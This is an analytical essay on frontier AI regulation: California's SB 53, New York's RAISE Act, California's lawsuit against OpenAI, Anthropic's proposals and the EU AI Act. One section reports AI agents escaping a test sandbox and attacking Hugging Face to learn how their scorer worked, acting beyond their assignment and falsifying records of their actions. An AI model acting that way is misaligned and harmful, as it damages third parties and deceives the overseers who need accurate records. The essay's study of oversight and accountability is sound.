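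Illinois added a requirement for large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 1047 would have required similar audits from 2026. An auditor who compares a company's framework with its records should notice a missing test. This makes the company more likely to be fined, so even a small fine becomes more of a deterrent. But auditors have little to check if the company commits to little in its framework.

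In 2026 the Minnesota Legislature considered a bill that revived New York's original approach. It would require developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute counted three states that had enacted frontier AI laws, and Minnesota was not one of them. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a state can still require a company to keep an adequate test in its plan without specifying which one.

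### The skipped test under SB 53 and RAISE

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case had a framework or protocol that met each law's requirements and promised the biological weapons test, but released its model without running the test. The case doesn't specify the company's revenue, but if it was below $500 million the year before, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would not require the company to have a framework or fine it for ignoring one. The original RAISE Act would have covered the company regardless of revenue because it spent $200 million on computing power.

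| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company covered? | Only with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Only with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Order to run the test | Not listed; probably available under the Unfair Competition Law | Listed | Not listed; possible under general powers |
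| Ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| If the company drops the test from its plan before release | Probably no violation, if it publishes the change and its reasons | State could still challenge the plan and the release | Probably no violation, if it publishes the change and its reasons |

If the company is large enough, SB 53 makes the gap fairly easy to find. When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. Anyone could compare the summary with the framework and notice that the promised test was missing. Falsely reporting a test would be another violation, with another penalty of up to $1 million. The company may redact details for reasons such as public safety, a plausible excuse when the test concerns biological weapons, so the employee's report to the attorney general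 could still be decisive. SB 53 protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation, but neither version of RAISE has whistleblower provisions.

The fine alone would probably not have changed the company's decision. In the earlier example, a company worth $5 billion saved $100 million by skipping the test and expected to lose about $25 million more in damages. SB 53 adds at most $1 million if the company is honest about the gap. The original RAISE Act would have added $10 million, still far too little. New York's attorney general could also have asked a judge to suspend the model until the company ran the test, and losing months of sales might have cost more than the test's delay.

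If the company deletes the test from its framework the day before release, the state probably has no case under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. The company would have to publish a justification, which would look bad, but neither law lets an official reject it. Under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have argued that a protocol without any biological testing did not describe a real procedure for finding an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could also have argued that releasing the model untested was unlawful, whatever the protocol promised.

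## 2026: a lawsuit after an AI break-in, and proposals to block models in advance

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. California responded with a lawsuit based on much older laws. By the end of November, the head of Anthropic was asking for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models in advance, though in 2024 the company had wanted to limit what the state could do before harm occurred.

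### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were working as agents, pursuing a task by themselves using software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face.

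The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so those agents looked for ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but still joined.

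The investigators used AI agents to read much of the more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they described these agents as often unreliable. Their account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did is therefore less certain than the basic facts, which OpenAI does not dispute.

The damage was small by the standards of frontier AI laws. Xinhua reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or applications. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI maintains that it realised it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

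### What California alleges

Before California sued, a coalition of 15 other states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, which City & State PA (2026) quoted in August, the states suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November.

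The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

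Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of deception, alleging that it assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27.

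The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 per violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalty would depend on what a judge counted as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the judge instead counted each user OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The demand for profits is harder to value because OpenAI was not selling the experiment. Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's earnings to the way it tested its models, or to customers' trust in its promises.

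OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

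Pusateri has a point about who gets sued. When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, but the others may have had escapes they did not disclose. If states sue the companies that admit to incidents, the rest have a reason to admit less. METR's investigators similarly wrote that their own report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate. But part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents. Requiring every developer to report escapes would remove most of the advantage of keeping quiet, and SB 53 was supposed to create a similar requirement.

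### Why SB 53 did so little

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, which injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. In KQED's reading, the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading is probably too generous to the company. SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The attorney general could have argued that the agents had deceived the developer. OpenAI would have replied that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that the risk of a catastrophe was no higher than before. A state should be able to learn that hundreds of agents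 have attacked another company before anyone wins that argument.

The deception claim seems to fit SB 53 better, since that law penalizes false statements, but the state would have had to tie OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold and lets a judge order changes, which SB 53's penalty section does not. The older law therefore better suits a state that mainly wants OpenAI to run its tests differently. Bonta could still plead a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law.

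SB 1047 would have given him more, because its main penalty applied after harm on any scale. If the state had shown that careless testing broke the developer's duties, the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million. OpenAI would probably also have had to report the attack to the attorney general within 72 hours, since agents that break into other companies on their own initiative are good evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

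Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. In September the lead legislators behind the three state frontier laws called the behaviour of recent agents a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They appealed to the laboratories' sense of responsibility, urging them to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe.

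### A small harm before a large one

The suit came after one company had suffered a limited loss, so its timing matches trigger 5, actual harm of any size. But Bonta's legal claims depend much less on that harm. The deception claim is close to trigger 1, a false document or statement, because a company can deceive the public about its safety practices before anyone is hurt. The nuisance claim is mostly about what might happen next, so it resembles trigger 3, an unreasonable risk. If a court accepts these claims, the state could in principle have sued in June, a month before the break-in.

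The state did not know enough to act before the attack. It learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents from an investigation that began afterward. The harm therefore mattered mainly because it alerted officials, which a reporting duty or an inspector could have done without anyone being harmed.

The break-in was nearly the ideal accident for people who rely on liability. The harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and it came before any catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own experiment, so nobody has to divide the blame between a developer and a criminal. The company also changed its behaviour, reporting in August that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. These precautions should make a larger attack by escaped agents less likely, though they would do little to stop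 a customer from using a model to make a pathogen.

OpenAI announced these changes nearly three months before the lawsuit, so embarrassment or fear of another escape may have influenced it more than the courts did. It may also have expected to be sued.

California is asking for penalties, restitution and profits, so the suit would not test Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts use punitive damages to make companies pay for the catastrophes they risked. Punitive damages would probably require a claim by Hugging Face or one of its customers, and a court willing to estimate how much worse the attack could have been.

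*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This could come true if agents get better at falsifying records. A victim cannot sue a developer if nobody can trace the attack to the developer's models.

### Anthropic's change of position

In July 2024 Anthropic wanted to let developers decide what their safety plans contained and to abolish the state office that would have issued guidance on them. By June 2026 it was proposing an agency with more power than that office would have had. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would have developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish their findings and answer to the agency, which would have authority to act on the results.

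Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, because the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not block a release.

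Anthropic also proposed civil penalties based on a company's global annual revenue, which would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). This would avoid the main weakness of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty, which is too small to matter much to the largest companies.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as releases.

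The extension to training matters because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. A government that could only block releases could not have blocked that model before the attack. Even a power over training would need to cover the conditions in which a company tests its trained models, because Bonta alleges failures in the testing environment.

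In 2024, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, once best practices were better established. The date was about right, but his reasons have changed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". His case now is that the danger is arriving before the science has matured in the way he was waiting for.

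He also thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He argues that commercial pressure can push those choices in the wrong direction and that only a law can make every developer comply. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he pointed out in June that legislation also moves slowly. He therefore wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

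Anthropic's 2024 objection still applies to some of the proposals to block models in advance. If officials were likely to enforce the wrong safety standards when the science was young, they could also block the wrong models. The best reply is that blocking a model requires less knowledge than prescribing how to make it safe. If a model gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, an official can refuse its release without knowing the best way to fix it. Many test results will be ambiguous, and those decisions will be harder. When a block is unnecessary, the developer loses sales and the public loses some benefits, but the government can lift the block, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Anthropic has kept some of its earlier caution, and warned in its June proposal against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulatory power.

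Amodei has also changed his view of what liability can do. In 2024 his company offered liability after a catastrophe largely in exchange for limits on enforcement before harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting regulation "in addition to" liability, because neither is enough alone. He would keep the ordinary duty of reasonable care, and a company that complied with the new regulations could still be sued. Shavell recommended a similar combination in the 1980s for harms too large for a company to pay for.

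### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

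This objection would be strong against a rule that treated every model alike, but Anthropic's June framework covers models with dangerous capabilities and uses revenue and spending thresholds to target very large developers. It would not cover a small company adapting a model for its accounts department. Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. Raising the thresholds would help with Sacks's problem but make this one worse.

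The large laboratories could also benefit in less obvious ways. They know most about testing, so they would have a lot of influence over which tests a regulator adopted. There are also few qualified evaluators, and they depend on the companies for access to models. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence. Anthropic wants governments to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding, which would reduce the problem if governments did it well.

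A waiting period would hold back the developer with the strongest model, though, and give its rivals time to catch up. The rule would protect the leading companies only if the costs of testing and auditing kept new companies out altogether.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had already set out his alternative in September, when he told the companies to go ahead and slow down voluntarily. He thought product liability and market pressure would discipline them, and he objected to an approval process that replaced product liability. Amodei does not want to replace it either, so they disagree less on that point than they appear to.

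They disagree more about whether voluntary restraint can work. Sacks also rejected the idea of suspending antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel". Without a waiver, rivals that agree to slow down together take a legal risk, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks, but a company that believes its competitors are careless has a reason not to do much more. A legal requirement would solve this problem because it would bind all the companies without needing their agreement.

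### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act treats the most powerful of these as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

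The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider that refuses, or that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The Commission can use these powers even if no one has been hurt, and without first persuading a court, although the company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

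The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act combines grounds for enforcement that American legislators have mostly kept separate. The Commission can fine a provider for a missing document, as California can under SB 53, and challenge the quality of its safety work, as New York's attorney general could have done under the original RAISE Act. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. They largely don't cover an unreleased model that escapes during a test in California, so the Commission's powers would have been of limited use against the Hugging Face attack.

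The EU is also expanding liability. From 9 December 2026, its product liability rules will treat standalone software as a product and impose strict liability for its defects. Constantin presents this as the same choice that Sacks made, which is right as far as liability goes. But the EU will also have a regulator that can act before harm, whereas Sacks wants to rely mainly on liability. The new rules also compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

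### Congress and the state laws

American legislators have proposed similar powers but have not enacted them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model. A company that deployed one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release its model. Anthropic's June framework would go further by letting the government block that release.

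By September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that month that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the companies' warnings. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord has no penalties of its own, but if Bonta's deception claim succeeds, a company that publicly promised to follow it and then ignored it might be exposed to liability under California's consumer law.

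In early December, federal legislation was still largely stalled. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that new legislation would also have to survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance for lighter rules that both sides could accept. Such rules would more likely resemble SB 53 than Amodei's plan.

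A federal law could also weaken enforcement before harm. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws, and Republicans have tried several times to do this for AI. In 2025 Congress rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general then opposed an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Bonta also opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in early December 2026 Congress had still not pre-empted state AI laws.

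Amodei wants any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic held that state laws should stay in place unless Congress at least matched the rigour of the company's own proposal. A pre-emption clause that overrode only laws written specifically for AI could remove the state penalties for ignoring a safety plan but leave the Unfair Competition Law and negligence law in place. Victims could still sue after a harm, and an attorney general could still sue over broken promises, but no state could require a developer to write a safety plan.

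### The skipped test under the powers of late 2026

The company in the hypothetical case promised to test its model for biological weapons risks, released it without running the test, and harmed nobody. Its options look very different under the laws and proposals of late 2026.

| Law or proposal | What the government could do before harm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Sue over the misleading promise, for up to $2,500 per violation and an order to change the practice | In force |
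| EU AI Act | Demand the records, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Fine the company at least $1 million a day if it stayed out of federal testing | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Block or reverse the release, and fine the company according to its revenue | Proposal |

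Bonta's deception theory would give California a case even if SB 53 did not exist. The company told the public that it would run the test and then sold the model as if it had. The state would need to show only that the promise was misleading, not that the model was dangerous. A company that had admitted on the day of release that it had not run the test would have a much better defence.

If the company sells its model in Europe, the European Commission can order its own evaluation of the model and fine the company for refusing access. No American official in the earlier versions of this case could order such an evaluation independently. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a judge to order the missing test. The Commission's evaluation could give regulators evidence that the company had chosen not to produce.

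The fine alone might still not be enough to make a company run the test. A company worth $5 billion needed to expect a penalty of about $75 million before the test made financial sense. If its revenue is $500 million, the maximum European fine is about €15 million. Under the federal bill, a company that stayed out of the testing programme would owe $75 million after 75 days, but one that took part and skipped its own extra test would owe nothing.

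Under Anthropic's proposal, skipping the test would no longer save the developer a month's delay, because it would lose sales for as long as its model stayed off the market. Deleting the test from its plan the day before release would not help either, if the agency had put biological weapons on the list of risks that every developer must test for. The agency would then be responsible for choosing the right tests, a job that Anthropic had not trusted a state office to do in 2024.
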